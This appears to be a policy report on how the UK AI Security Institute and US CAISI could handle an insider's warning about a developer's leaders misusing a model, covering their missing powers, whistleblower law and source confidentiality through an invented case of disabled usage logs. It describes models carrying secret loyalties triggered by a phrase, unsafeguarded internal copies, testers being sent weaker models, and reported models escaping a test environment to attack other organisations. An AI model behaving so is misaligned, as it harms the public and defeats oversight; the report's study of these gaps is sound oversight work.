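# What government AI safety institutes can do with an insider's warning when they cannot compel a developer

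## What the institutes are, and which powers they lack

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies advanced AI models and tests them for danger. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their staff try, for example, to get a model to explain how to make a biological weapon or to break into a computer network, and then report the results to the company and the government. They focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which only a handful of companies (the developers) can train. The developers agree to this testing voluntarily, and an institute cannot fine them, search their offices or order them to switch a model off.

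That arrangement suits measuring what a model can do. It is less suited to handling a message an institute might receive from a developer's employee who believes that the company's leaders are misusing a model for purposes they hide from the board, the staff or the authorities. An employee could have good reasons to write to an institute, because its researchers understand the technology, which few police officers do, and already deal with the company. The institute's options would then depend on where it sits in government, how many people it has and what the law lets it demand.

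### Two institutes and their changing names

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced AISI in November 2023 at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It replaced the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team set up earlier that year. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the idea to an earlier Downing Street meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute went on to test those companies' models, and has worked with the companies by consent since it began.

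*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding document from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave the institute three functions: testing models, doing research, and voluntarily exchanging information with companies and other governments. The institute would be "not a regulator", would not certify any model as safe, and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". The document set four priorities for testing, which were help to malicious actors, harm to society, weak safeguards and loss of human control. It did not identify a developer's leadership as a source of danger in any of them, although the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, warned in the foreword that AI could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few". The department also suggested a process for academics and the public to report harms from deployed systems,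 but its description did not include developers' employees or unreleased models.

The institute was originally called the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 Peter Kyle (2025), Donelan's successor as technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that "Security" better reflected its focus on serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up the science department. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and the cabinet.

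The American body has a similar history. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In autumn 2026 it renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). This report uses CAISI, as most writing about the centre does.

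Other governments have set up institutes following the same idea. The New York Times lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore, and South Korea also has one. Their similarity is little evidence of what legal powers they have, because each institute gets its powers from its own country's law.

### Money and staff

Published comparisons of AISI's and CAISI's funding disagree, mostly because they count different things. The AI Security Institute (AISI) puts its own funding at £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at the exchange rate the New York Times used in May 2026. CAISI gets $10 million a year, which ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. That ratio fits Transformer's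 higher figure of about $15 million for CAISI, which includes the $10 million appropriation and this year's half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

The New York Times reported a much larger figure of £360 million in government funding for AISI. That is more than five years' funding at £66 million a year, so it is very unlikely to be an annual budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026) promises the institute an additional £120 million, which neither ratio appears to include.

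The sources nearly agree on staff numbers. CNN's Hadas Gold, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, reports that CAISI has roughly 30 people and AISI three times as many, and the New York Times also counts about 100 employees at AISI. AISI itself claims more than 100 technical staff, not counting policy or operations staff, so it is probably somewhat more than three times CAISI's size.

When an employee brings a warning, an institute's headcount matters more than its budget. CAISI's 30 staff manage testing agreements with five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI). Neither institute hired its staff to investigate executives. AISI's specialists can get past a chatbot's safeguards in hours, but interviewing a frightened witness or working out from a company's records who approved what requires different skills.

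### Five powers

"Enforcement authority" is a loose term for at least five powers that a government body might need to act on an insider's warning. The first is to compel records, which means demanding logs, emails and training data, and going to court if the company refuses. The second is to enter premises, so that officials can copy those records before anyone deletes them. The third is to protect informants, by forbidding an employer to punish the person who came forward or by reversing a dismissal. The fourth is to penalise the company or its executives. The fifth, and strongest, is to order a company to halt the use, training or release of a model.

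American car safety testing is backed by law. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards, as ABC News points out. AISI and CAISI do the equivalent of the crash tests, but only on models that developers choose to share with them.

| Power | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Compel records | No. Developers share models and information by consent | No. Testing rests on voluntary agreements |
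| Enter premises | No. Staff visit by invitation | No. Staff visit by invitation |
| Protect informants | No. It cannot forbid or reverse a dismissal | No. It cannot forbid or reverse a dismissal |
| Penalise | No. It is not a regulator | No. No developer has to act on its findings |
| Stop | No. It takes no responsibility for release decisions | No. Its parent, the Commerce Department, can restrict exports |

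Several accounts support the British column. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. The New York Times goes further, reporting that it has no regulatory power of any kind, which also rules out forced entry and fines. The institute does not seem to want such powers, at least for now. Its staff wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

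Members of Parliament are less satisfied. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026, lists ten gaps in the handling of AI risks. Four bear directly on a warning about a developer's leaders: the lack of statutory powers for model access, of controls on internal deployment (the use of a model inside the company that made it), of a power to stop, and of protection for whistleblowers.

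Transformer reports that nobody in the US federal government or at the developers has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, and that no statute sets out its responsibilities. The White House has since kept to the voluntary approach. A June 2026 executive order set up a review of frontier models before release that is optional for developers, and in September President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

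The law leaves access to the developer, so the same company can share one model with an institute and withhold another. In April 2026 Anthropic gave AISI access to Mythos, a model it was then keeping from the public because of its ability to find security flaws. No other government body outside the United States got access. Five months later, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI.

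Governments can still act against a developer when their institutes cannot. In 2026 the Commerce Department used an export ban to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable, for a time. CAISI is part of that department and seems to have tested the model only days before, yet Transformer found little sign that CAISI's evaluations affected the decision. An employee who warns an institute therefore has to hope that its staff, who understand the model, can persuade the officials who have the power to stop it.

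### What an employee might report

Leadership misuse covers several different acts. The simplest is secret use of a model inside the company. Developers commonly run new models in-house before release, largely to write code and do research. An executive could use the same model to outmanoeuvre the board or sway an election, without recording the work. An engineer who looks after the computing systems might notice activity that no project accounts for. But this use would not change the model, so even a very good test of the model would not reveal it.

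Leaders might also have a model's safeguards removed for a few people. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Developers have legitimate reasons to keep copies without them, since safety teams need to know what the bare model can do. It becomes misuse when a small group gets such a copy for its own ends without the safety team's knowledge. Testers who receive the ordinary version would still see it refuse dangerous requests.

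Someone who controls the training could also make a model favour one person. The model would behave normally for almost everyone but put, for instance, the chief executive's interests first when it mattered, perhaps only after a particular phrase. Researchers sometimes call this a secret loyalty. Because it lies in the model, a test could in principle find it, but testers who don't know the phrase would have a far better chance if they had the training records. AISI advertises "privileged access" to developers' "development approaches", while the New York Times reports that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how developers train the top models. These accounts could both be true if the companies explain their general methods but withhold the details, and an accusation of secret loyalty would depend on those details.

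Finally, leaders could mislead the testers by denying that an unfiltered copy exists, or by sending the institute a weaker model than the one their own staff use. This is probably the easiest accusation for an institute to take up, because the institute would have been the one misled and can compare the employee's account with what the company told it.

Employees usually try their own managers first. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes two who emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring or securing its newest models during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and attacked other organisations. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported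 problems.

This episode involved security rather than misuse by leadership, and the reporting describes warnings made inside the company, so it isn't evidence of how an institute would handle a warning. It does help explain why someone might give up on reporting internally. The executives set aside a warning about test security when the main thing at stake for them was a release date. Executives accused of misconduct would have a stronger reason to suppress the complaint.

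### The running case

An invented case illustrates what each missing power would mean in practice. Two engineers work for the same developer, one in London and one in San Francisco. They see that the chief executive's staff have used an unreleased model for three weeks with the usage logs switched off. Usage logs record who sent what to a model, and when. The engineers have two screenshots showing that the logging setting for the staff's accounts was off at the beginning and end of the three weeks, and a message in which a member of the staff asks for it to stay off. AISI and CAISI are both due to receive the model for testing in 30 days.

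This shows only that somebody deliberately turned the logs off. Whether it was misuse depends on what the staff asked the model to do, which remains unknown. The chief executive might be negotiating a merger and want no record that other employees could read. The company's lawyers might have asked for the setting for reasons they would rather not explain to engineers. Or the staff might be doing exactly what the two engineers fear. The engineers can't tell which explanation is true from the information they have.

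The logs would be the best record, but they probably do not exist. Other records may still show which account changed the setting, how much computing the staff used, and what they wrote to one another about it. The developer holds all of these records, and neither institute can make it hand them over. The developer can also postpone or cancel the test due in 30 days, and no law requires it to give a reason.

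## Whether the law protects an employee who tells an institute

The company might fire either engineer in the running case for writing to an institute, and it might also sue them for revealing its secrets. British and American law both protect some people who report wrongdoing, but how well depends on what they report and whom they tell. The London engineer gets little protection if she writes to AISI, because the law treats her letter much as it would treat one to a newspaper. Her colleague in San Francisco is safer writing to CAISI, as long as he has good reason to think somebody has broken the law.

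### What counts as wrongdoing in Britain

In Britain, sections 43B to 43H of the Employment Rights Act 1996 define a "protected disclosure". An employer who dismisses or otherwise punishes a worker for making one breaks the law, and the worker can claim compensation at an employment tribunal.

The employee must reasonably believe that her report is in the public interest and that it shows one of seven kinds of wrongdoing. The government's April 2026 guidance, *Whistleblowing*, lists them as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, a danger to health or safety, damage to the environment, sexual harassment, and the deliberate concealment of information about any of these. She keeps her protection even if she turns out to be mistaken, provided her belief was reasonable. But nobody can promise her protection beforehand, because only a tribunal can decide whether a report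 qualified.

The London engineer should easily meet the public-interest condition. Tribunals may consider how many people the wrongdoing affects, how serious it is, whether it was deliberate and how prominent the wrongdoer is. In this case, somebody deliberately turned off logging for a chief executive's staff while they used an unreleased frontier model.

She will find it harder to say what the wrongdoing was. Turning off usage logs is not in itself a crime. It could count as "deliberate concealment" only if it hid information that would show one of the other six kinds of wrongdoing, and she does not know what the staff did with the model.

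Breach of a legal obligation is probably her best ground. Company directors have a duty to use their powers for proper purposes, and a chief executive who secretly used the company's model for personal ends would probably breach it. An engineer in London could also rely on a breach of foreign law, because section 43B applies wherever the wrongdoing happens and whichever country's law it breaks. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risks from internal use. If this developer's framework promises to log such use, the missing logs may break Californian law.

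A danger to health or safety counts even if nobody has broken the law. For a future danger, the employee would have to believe that harm was likely, which the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted in *Kraus v Penna* as more probable than not. Three weeks of unlogged use would not support that belief.

### Whom a worker can tell

The conditions for protection get stricter the further removed the recipient of a report is from the company. Section 43C adds no further conditions for a worker who tells her employer, so the London engineer could go to a manager or the board once she had reasonable grounds for suspecting wrongdoing. The same section treats a report to an outsider as a report to the employer if the employer's own procedure allows it. A developer could therefore give its British staff good protection for writing to AISI by naming the institute in its whistleblowing policy. Section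 43D also adds no further conditions for a worker who seeks advice from a lawyer, so it is sensible to consult one first.

Section 43E covers reports to a minister, but only from people who work for public bodies with ministerial appointees. The developer is a private company, so the engineer cannot use this rule, even though AISI is part of a minister's department.

Section 43F covers prescribed persons, the bodies and offices that a government order names to receive disclosures on particular subjects. The worker must reasonably believe that the matter falls within the recipient's remit, and that her information and any allegation she makes are substantially true. The London engineer, for example, can truthfully describe what the two screenshots and the message show. If she also alleges that the chief executive is plotting to take over the company, she needs grounds for believing that too.

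All other recipients, from newspapers to foreign governments, fall under sections 43G and 43H, which set the most conditions.

### AISI's absence from the list

AISI is very probably still not a prescribed person under the Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014, which lists those persons and the subjects each covers. The version current in April 2026 did not include AISI. It also did not include the Science Secretary, whose department then ran the institute, or any minister in the Cabinet Office, which runs it now. The government added several recipients on 2 June 2026, including regulators for private security and for solicitors, but AISI does not appear to be among them. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of whistleblower protection as a gap in the handling of AI risks.

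Its lack of enforcement authority does not explain this, because a body can be a prescribed person without being able to punish anyone. The Security Industry Authority, which regulates private security, does have enforcement authority, yet workers who reported to it gained the stronger protection only that June (*Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place*, 2026). The same order added the Creative Industries Independent Standards Authority (CIISA), which hears complaints about harassment and similar behaviour in film, television, music and theatre. The law firm Wiggin (2026) describes CIISA as "very much not an investigatory or disciplinary body", and CIISA (2026) announced that its reporting service would not at first act on individual cases.

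The list does include recipients the London engineer could use. The Secretary of State for Business and Trade covers "fraud, and other misconduct, in relation to companies", which fairly describes a chief executive secretly misusing the company's model. The government's list for workers, also titled *Whistleblowing*, directs such reports to the intelligence team of the Insolvency Service, an agency that investigates company misconduct. The Information Commissioner covers breaches of data protection law, which could be relevant if the staff fed personal data into the model. The Serious Fraud Office covers serious or complex fraud.

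The engineer could also write to any member of the House of Commons. The order's entry for MPs covers "any matter specified in this column", so she can report to an MP anything she could report to anyone else on the list. This gives her clearer protection than writing to AISI, but an MP cannot demand the company's records, fine it or stop it, and probably knows far less about frontier models than AISI's staff do.

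### The tests for telling AISI or a newspaper

Under section 43G the London engineer must reasonably believe that her information and any allegation in it are substantially true. She must not be acting for personal gain, and sending the report must be reasonable in all the circumstances. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added these sections to the 1996 Act, also requires one of the following:

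- She reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she tells it or a prescribed person.
- No prescribed person covers the matter, and she reasonably believes that if she told her employer, someone would probably conceal or destroy the evidence.
- She has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing.

She has most reason to fear that evidence will be destroyed, since account records and messages could disappear within a day of a complaint. But she probably cannot rely on that fear as a ground for protection, because the list already includes the Business Secretary for company misconduct. She could argue that a breach of California's AI law falls outside every entry on the list, but a tribunal might well decide that it is still company misconduct.

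The fear of punishment is easier to invoke when the accused runs the company. Still, she must believe that the company *will* punish her, and general unease may not be enough. A threat would help her a good deal, as would the dismissal of a colleague who asked about the logs, but neither has happened.

That leaves an earlier report, which she can make herself. Telling her manager would count, but it might alert the people she suspects. Telling an MP or the Insolvency Service would also count and probably would not alert them. She could then send AISI the same information. A tribunal would consider what the earlier recipient had done, or could reasonably have done, with her report, so her case would look weaker if she wrote to AISI an hour after writing to her MP than if she had waited two weeks without a reply. AISI's test is due in 30 days, so she cannot wait much longer than two weeks.

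The engineer would still have to show that writing to AISI was reasonable. The Act lists several things for a tribunal to consider, including how serious the wrongdoing is, whether it is continuing, and "the identity of the person to whom the disclosure is made". AISI differs most from a newspaper on the last of these. Its staff understand the evidence, already handle developers' confidential information and have no reason to publish it, although freedom-of-information law gives outsiders some claim on government files. A company would struggle to show that a short, factual letter to AISI had harmed it. It might argue that the engineer should have gone to someone with the power to act, and a tribunal could find some merit in that. Writing to AISI seems much more defensible than going to the press, but I know of no tribunal ruling on the point.

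Section 43H drops the list of alternatives when the wrongdoing is "exceptionally serious", a phrase the Act does not define. The section's wording also requires the wrongdoing to be exceptionally serious in fact, so a worker's reasonable belief that it is would not be enough. A chief executive's secret attempt to seize power would surely qualify and a merger negotiation without logs would not, but the engineer cannot tell which of them she has seen.

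Her employment contract almost certainly includes a confidentiality clause. Wiggin points out that such clauses cannot lawfully prevent a protected disclosure. This is only limited help if she writes to AISI, because the clause still binds her unless the letter passes all the tests above.

### California's two statutes

Two California laws may protect the San Francisco engineer. The older one, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, forbids employers to retaliate against an employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency. CAISI is a government agency, and the section does not require the agency to have any power over the company. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) called the section the most important existing protection for employees of frontier developers, but said its main weakness is that it covers only violations of law.

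SB 53, in force since January 2026, was partly a response to that weakness. It protects a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This definition covers a member of a safety team but probably not an engineer who maintains the computing systems, although he could argue that usage logs help a company detect such incidents. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends protecting everyone involved in AI development, including contractors and outside evaluators.

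A covered employee may report either a violation of SB 53's rules for developers or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. Violations include failing to follow the published safety framework and making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

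The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting with "no meaningful human oversight" to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The requirement that there be no meaningful oversight fits leadership misuse very badly. A chief executive who directs a model to attack a rival's network is supplying the human oversight, so the attack probably falls outside the definition however much damage it does. Ganz and Koch would have the law cover a catastrophe however it came about.

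The narrow definition of a covered employee matters less when an employee reports a violation of law. SB 53 is a state statute, so any employee may report a breach of it under section 1102.5. If the developer committed to logging in its framework, the San Francisco engineer can report the missing logs whatever his job is.

SB 53 allows covered employees to report to the state's Attorney General, to "a federal authority", or to certain people inside the company. It does not define "federal authority", but on an ordinary reading CAISI counts because it belongs to a federal department. A company might argue that an "authority" must have power over somebody, but the legislature could have written "regulatory agency" if it had meant that. AISI is not a federal authority on any reading.

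The statute also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but it need not share a report with an officer accused in it. This exception is useful when the accused is the chief executive, but only if the people who run the channel are willing to bypass their boss.

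### The federal bill

In 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with three Republican and three Democratic colleagues. It would protect reports of lawbreaking, of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a model, and of a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. The bill would also void any contract that waived these rights. Bullock and Arnold trace much of the demand for it to May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad non-disparagement agreements or lose their vested equity. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the agreements.

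They thought the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. Congress does not seem to have passed it, since Ganz and Koch still described the gap for lawful dangers as open in July 2026. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Even if the bill became law, it might not protect an employee who writes to CAISI. As introduced, it covers reports made inside the company or to regulatory officials and agencies, law enforcement, the Attorney General and Congress. CAISI does not regulate anyone. An employee could argue that CAISI qualifies because it is part of the Commerce Department, which regulates exports, but it would be safer to write to a member of Congress, who could then consult CAISI. Ganz and Koch argue that the agencies receiving these reports need technical expertise in AI, and that having an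 agency with the power to act on the reports is just as important. The bill mostly covers reports to bodies with that power, though CAISI has the expertise.

### Trade secrets

A company that cannot fire an employee for making a report may still try to sue over its contents. A federal law, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), gives some immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law. It covers a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local government official, or to a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". CAISI's staff are federal officials, so a confidential report to them of suspected lawbreaking meets these terms.

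The immunity covers only trade-secret claims, so a company could still threaten to sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement. Bullock and Arnold think such a suit might fail against a genuine whistleblower, but that the threat alone could keep people quiet. The immunity also does not stop an employer from dismissing the employee, and it does not excuse breaking into a system to get the evidence.

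The two screenshots in the running case probably reveal no trade secret worth suing over. An engineer who suspected a secret loyalty would be in a harder position, because the evidence would be in the training data and methods, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

An American engineer might prefer to write to AISI, which has more staff and is further from American politics. The immunity does not cover this, because British officials are not federal, state or local officials. SB 53 does not cover it either. Section 1102.5 refers to "a government or law enforcement agency", but it would be risky to assume that a court would include a foreign one. The engineer could also break criminal law. Under 18 U.S.C. 1831, a person who passes on stolen trade secrets knowing that this will benefit a foreign government faces up to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors would probably have little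 interest in someone who warned a close ally about a dangerous model, but the engineer would be relying on their judgement. He can avoid the problem by giving the material to an American lawyer, who can take it to CAISI.

### Dangerous but lawful conduct

Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose own tests find that a new model can, with a little manipulation, plan and execute devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, publicly misdescribes the test results and releases the model. When they wrote, it was doubtful whether the law protected an employee who reported this to the government, because it was unclear whether the company had broken a law. SB 53 has since made much of this conduct unlawful, at least in California, by forbidding materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

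Misuse by a company's leaders can be harder to match to a law. Suppose the chief executive's staff spent the three weeks having the model analyze each board member's weaknesses and draft a plan to make the chief executive impossible to remove. If they obtained the information legally and the plan used only persuasion, it might not be a crime. A breach of the chief executive's duties to the company would be arguable at best. The plan would not endanger anyone's health or safety, so the London engineer could not rely on the British category that requires no lawbreaking. In California, the plan would not pose a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, and section 1102.5 requires a violation of law. The trade-secret immunity would not apply either, because it depends on a suspected violation. The federal bill might cover such a plan if the plan threatened national security, but Bullock and Arnold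 expect that the bill would not protect reports of highly speculative harms.

The developer's promises therefore affect how much its employees can safely report, and they have less protection if its framework doesn't mention logging.

### How the rules apply to the two engineers

The table assumes that each engineer sends only the screenshots and the message, and does not claim to know what the staff were doing.

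| Rule | London engineer | San Francisco engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Employment Rights Act, telling the company | Protected if she reasonably suspects a breach of a legal obligation | Does not apply |
| Employment Rights Act, telling an MP or the Insolvency Service | Protected on the same ground, if she also reasonably believes the report is substantially true and within their remit | Does not apply |
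| Employment Rights Act, telling AISI | Doubtful at first, better once she has told the company, an MP or the Insolvency Service | Does not apply |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Almost certainly does not apply | Protects a report to CAISI if he has reasonable cause to suspect a violation of law |
| SB 53 | Almost certainly does not apply | Probably no protection unless his job includes safety risks, and then only for a breach of SB 53 |
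| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not in force | Not in force, and might not cover CAISI |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Immunity from American trade-secret claims if she reports suspected lawbreaking to CAISI, but not if she reports to AISI | The same |

Both engineers would be in a much stronger position if they read the company's published framework before writing to anyone. If the company promised in it to log internal use, each of them could report a suspected breach of law. Otherwise, the London engineer would have to rely on the chief executive's duties as a director, and her colleague would have to find another law that the staff might have broken.

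Winning a case later may not undo the damage. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Existing whistleblower laws do not explicitly mention equity, though Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let an employee recover it. Many of the industry's workers in the United States are foreign citizens whose visas depend on their jobs. If the San Francisco engineer is one of them, he might have to leave the country before a court hears his case.

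## Receiving the warning and keeping its source secret

Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a channel, policy or contact for insiders who want to report a developer. The only contact heading on CAISI's home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is for media inquiries. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, from December 2025, offers a form only for people who want a job or a research partnership. AISI's page on the British government's website gives its mission and parent department but no reporting channel.

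Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed that Congress create a voluntary reporting hub for AI whistleblowers, probably at NIST. NIST does not seem to run one. The European Union's AI Office has a channel for insiders, which Ganz and Koch describe as the world's first to specialise in AI. But the AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act, so it is a regulator rather than a safety institute.

An engineer who wants to warn AISI or CAISI today would have to use a general address or approach a member of staff she knows. Many people may read a general inbox, and replies may be slow. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI may handle a warning about a developer differently from a meeting request from MPs, but a similar delay would be too long for the engineers in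 the running case, who have only 30 days before the test.

### How a company could identify the source

The engineers' evidence could identify them, because very few people may know what they know. Their two screenshots show the same settings page three weeks apart. Suppose 40 people at the company can open that page and the company records each visit, which it may well do even if it has stopped logging what the chief executive's staff ask the model. If nine people opened the page on the first date and seven on the second, perhaps only one or two opened it on both. The message asking for logging to stay off would help the company narrow its search further, because only the message's recipients should have a copy.

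An institute could therefore expose its source with one careless question. If AISI asked the developer why logging was off for the chief executive's staff between two particular dates, the company would know within an hour which records to search. It might not need to be certain who the source was, because executives who suspected five engineers could cut off access for all five.

The institute's need for the developer's goodwill makes a mistake like this more likely. CAISI is officially the industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government. Staff who have spent years building relationships with developers will be tempted to call a friendly contact at the company and clear the matter up informally.

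Safety institutes also have reason to fear offending developers. In September 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model from AISI, a first for a major model according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The British government did not criticise the company directly. A spokesperson said that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic". That reply is sensible for a body that wants to test the next model, but it might not reassure an employee who is thinking of reporting a developer.

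### What a workable intake needs

An institute could fix much of this without a new law by naming one officer, with a deputy, to open every insider's report and decide who else needs to read it. The officer would keep a list of everyone who had seen the report. If the source's name later reached the company, the institute could use the list to trace the leak. People also tend to be careful when they know they are on such a list.

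The officer must be able to ask questions without knowing who is answering. An anonymous letter doesn't allow this, and an ordinary email account can reveal its owner. Newspapers solve this problem with a website that gives each source a random code. The source uses the code to return, read questions and reply without giving a name or address. A lawyer can also carry messages in both directions, and can confirm that the client works for the developer. Either way, the source should stay off the company's devices and networks.

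The source also needs proof of what she sent and when. If the company dismisses her, she may have to show a tribunal that her report came before the dismissal. An email saying "thank you for your report" would expose her if a colleague saw it on her phone, so a reference number that means nothing to anyone else is safer.

Ganz and Koch recommend fixed deadlines for replies, and cite the EU's whistleblowing directive, which requires an acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months. They argue that without deadlines, people tend to assume nobody will act, and they call this assumption the main deterrent to reporting. Three months would be too slow here, because the test would be over before the engineers got any feedback.

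Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because the institutes hire from the companies they test. In mid-2026 the *About* page of the AI Security Institute (AISI) listed Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, as chief technology officer. Its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. This experience is much of why AISI is useful to a whistleblower, but a former employee may still own shares in the company or be close friends with the accused.

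People also move from government to developers. Matt Clifford chaired ARIA, a British public research agency, while working for Anthropic, and announced his resignation in September 2026 after criticism of the dual role. TNW's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that he was to stay until November, with safeguards against conflicts of interest. An intake officer should therefore ask about job applications as well as past jobs.

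These checks are best done before a warning arrives. If the officer has to ask colleagues whether they own shares in a particular developer, the whole office will soon know that a warning has come in about it. An up-to-date register of every employee's past employers, shareholdings, close relationships and job applications would let the officer choose readers without asking anyone.

The people who negotiate access to models should not see the report. They speak to the developer every week, and someone who knows about an accusation may give it away by pausing or asking an unusual question. Not knowing also spares them from having to lie. AISI could manage this separation fairly easily, but the much smaller CAISI would probably need to borrow an officer or a lawyer from elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

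AISI could take most of its written procedure from *Whistleblowing*, the government's guidance for prescribed persons. Prescribed persons must follow set policies when handling disclosures and publish yearly totals, leaving out anything that could identify the whistleblower or the employer. AISI would have to be careful even with totals, because if it received one report in a year when only one developer had submitted a model, the total might identify that developer.

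### What CAISI can promise

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone, including journalists and the accused company's lawyers, ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Even then it must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

Exemption 6 is the most useful one for the San Francisco engineer. It covers personal information whose release would be a "clearly unwarranted invasion of personal privacy", and courts weigh that invasion against what the information would reveal to the public about the government's conduct. An engineer's name reveals almost nothing about how CAISI does its job, so CAISI should be able to withhold it. But a records officer who has never worked at the company may black out the name and leave in the two dates, not realizing that they could identify the engineer.

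Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. It might keep technical details of the unreleased model out of public view, but it does not protect the person who disclosed them. Executive Order 12,600 requires agencies to notify whoever submitted confidential commercial information before releasing it. The submitter here is the engineer, and an official who mistakenly notified the developer instead would alert the company to the letter's existence.

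Exemption 7(D) protects confidential sources, but only in records that the government compiled "for law enforcement purposes". According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 7*, that phrase includes civil and regulatory law, and an agency with both enforcement and other duties must show that the records concern a law it has authority to enforce. CAISI enforces no laws. In a closely similar case described in FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 7*, a federal appeals court refused to treat records of a CIA investigation as law enforcement records because the statute that created the CIA denies it law enforcement powers. Congress never expressly denied such powers to CAISI, and another part of the Commerce Department enforces export controls, so a government lawyer could argue that the exemption applies, but I would not advise a source to rely on it.

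A referral to law enforcement could change this. In *John Doe Agency v. John Doe Corp.* (1989), the Supreme Court held that records can qualify if the government compiles them for law enforcement at any time before it invokes the exemption. The Department of Justice also cites a case in which an unsigned, unsolicited letter qualified because an agency used it to start a criminal investigation. If CAISI passed the engineer's letter to the FBI and the FBI opened a case, 7(D) would probably begin to protect him. He would not have that protection against a request that arrived before then.

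The exemption also depends on what the officer tells the source. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 7(D)* explains that the government must show that the source spoke under an express assurance of confidentiality or in circumstances that implied one. The Supreme Court made implied assurances harder to prove, according to FOIA Update's *Landano Decision Requires Greater Disclosure* (1993). CAISI should therefore promise confidentiality in writing before it asks for evidence, in case the letter later becomes part of an investigation. Under the statutory text in the Department of Justice's *Exemption 7(D)*, the exemption protects everything a confidential source supplied only in a criminal or national security intelligence investigation. In other enforcement cases, it protects only what could identify the source.

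CAISI could honestly promise to resist releasing the engineer's name and to consult him before releasing anything from his letter, but it could not promise that the letter would stay secret. The safest course is for his lawyer to withhold his name from CAISI, so that it has no name to release.

### What AISI can promise

British law offers a confidential source somewhat more protection. Section 41 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information from disclosure if a public body obtained it from someone else and somebody could sue for breach of confidence if it were published. The exemption applies whether or not the body enforces any law. AISI could strengthen its position by agreeing in writing, at the start, to keep the London engineer's letter confidential. But a court can excuse a breach of confidence that serves the public interest, and section 41 does not cover AISI's own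 opinions of the letter.

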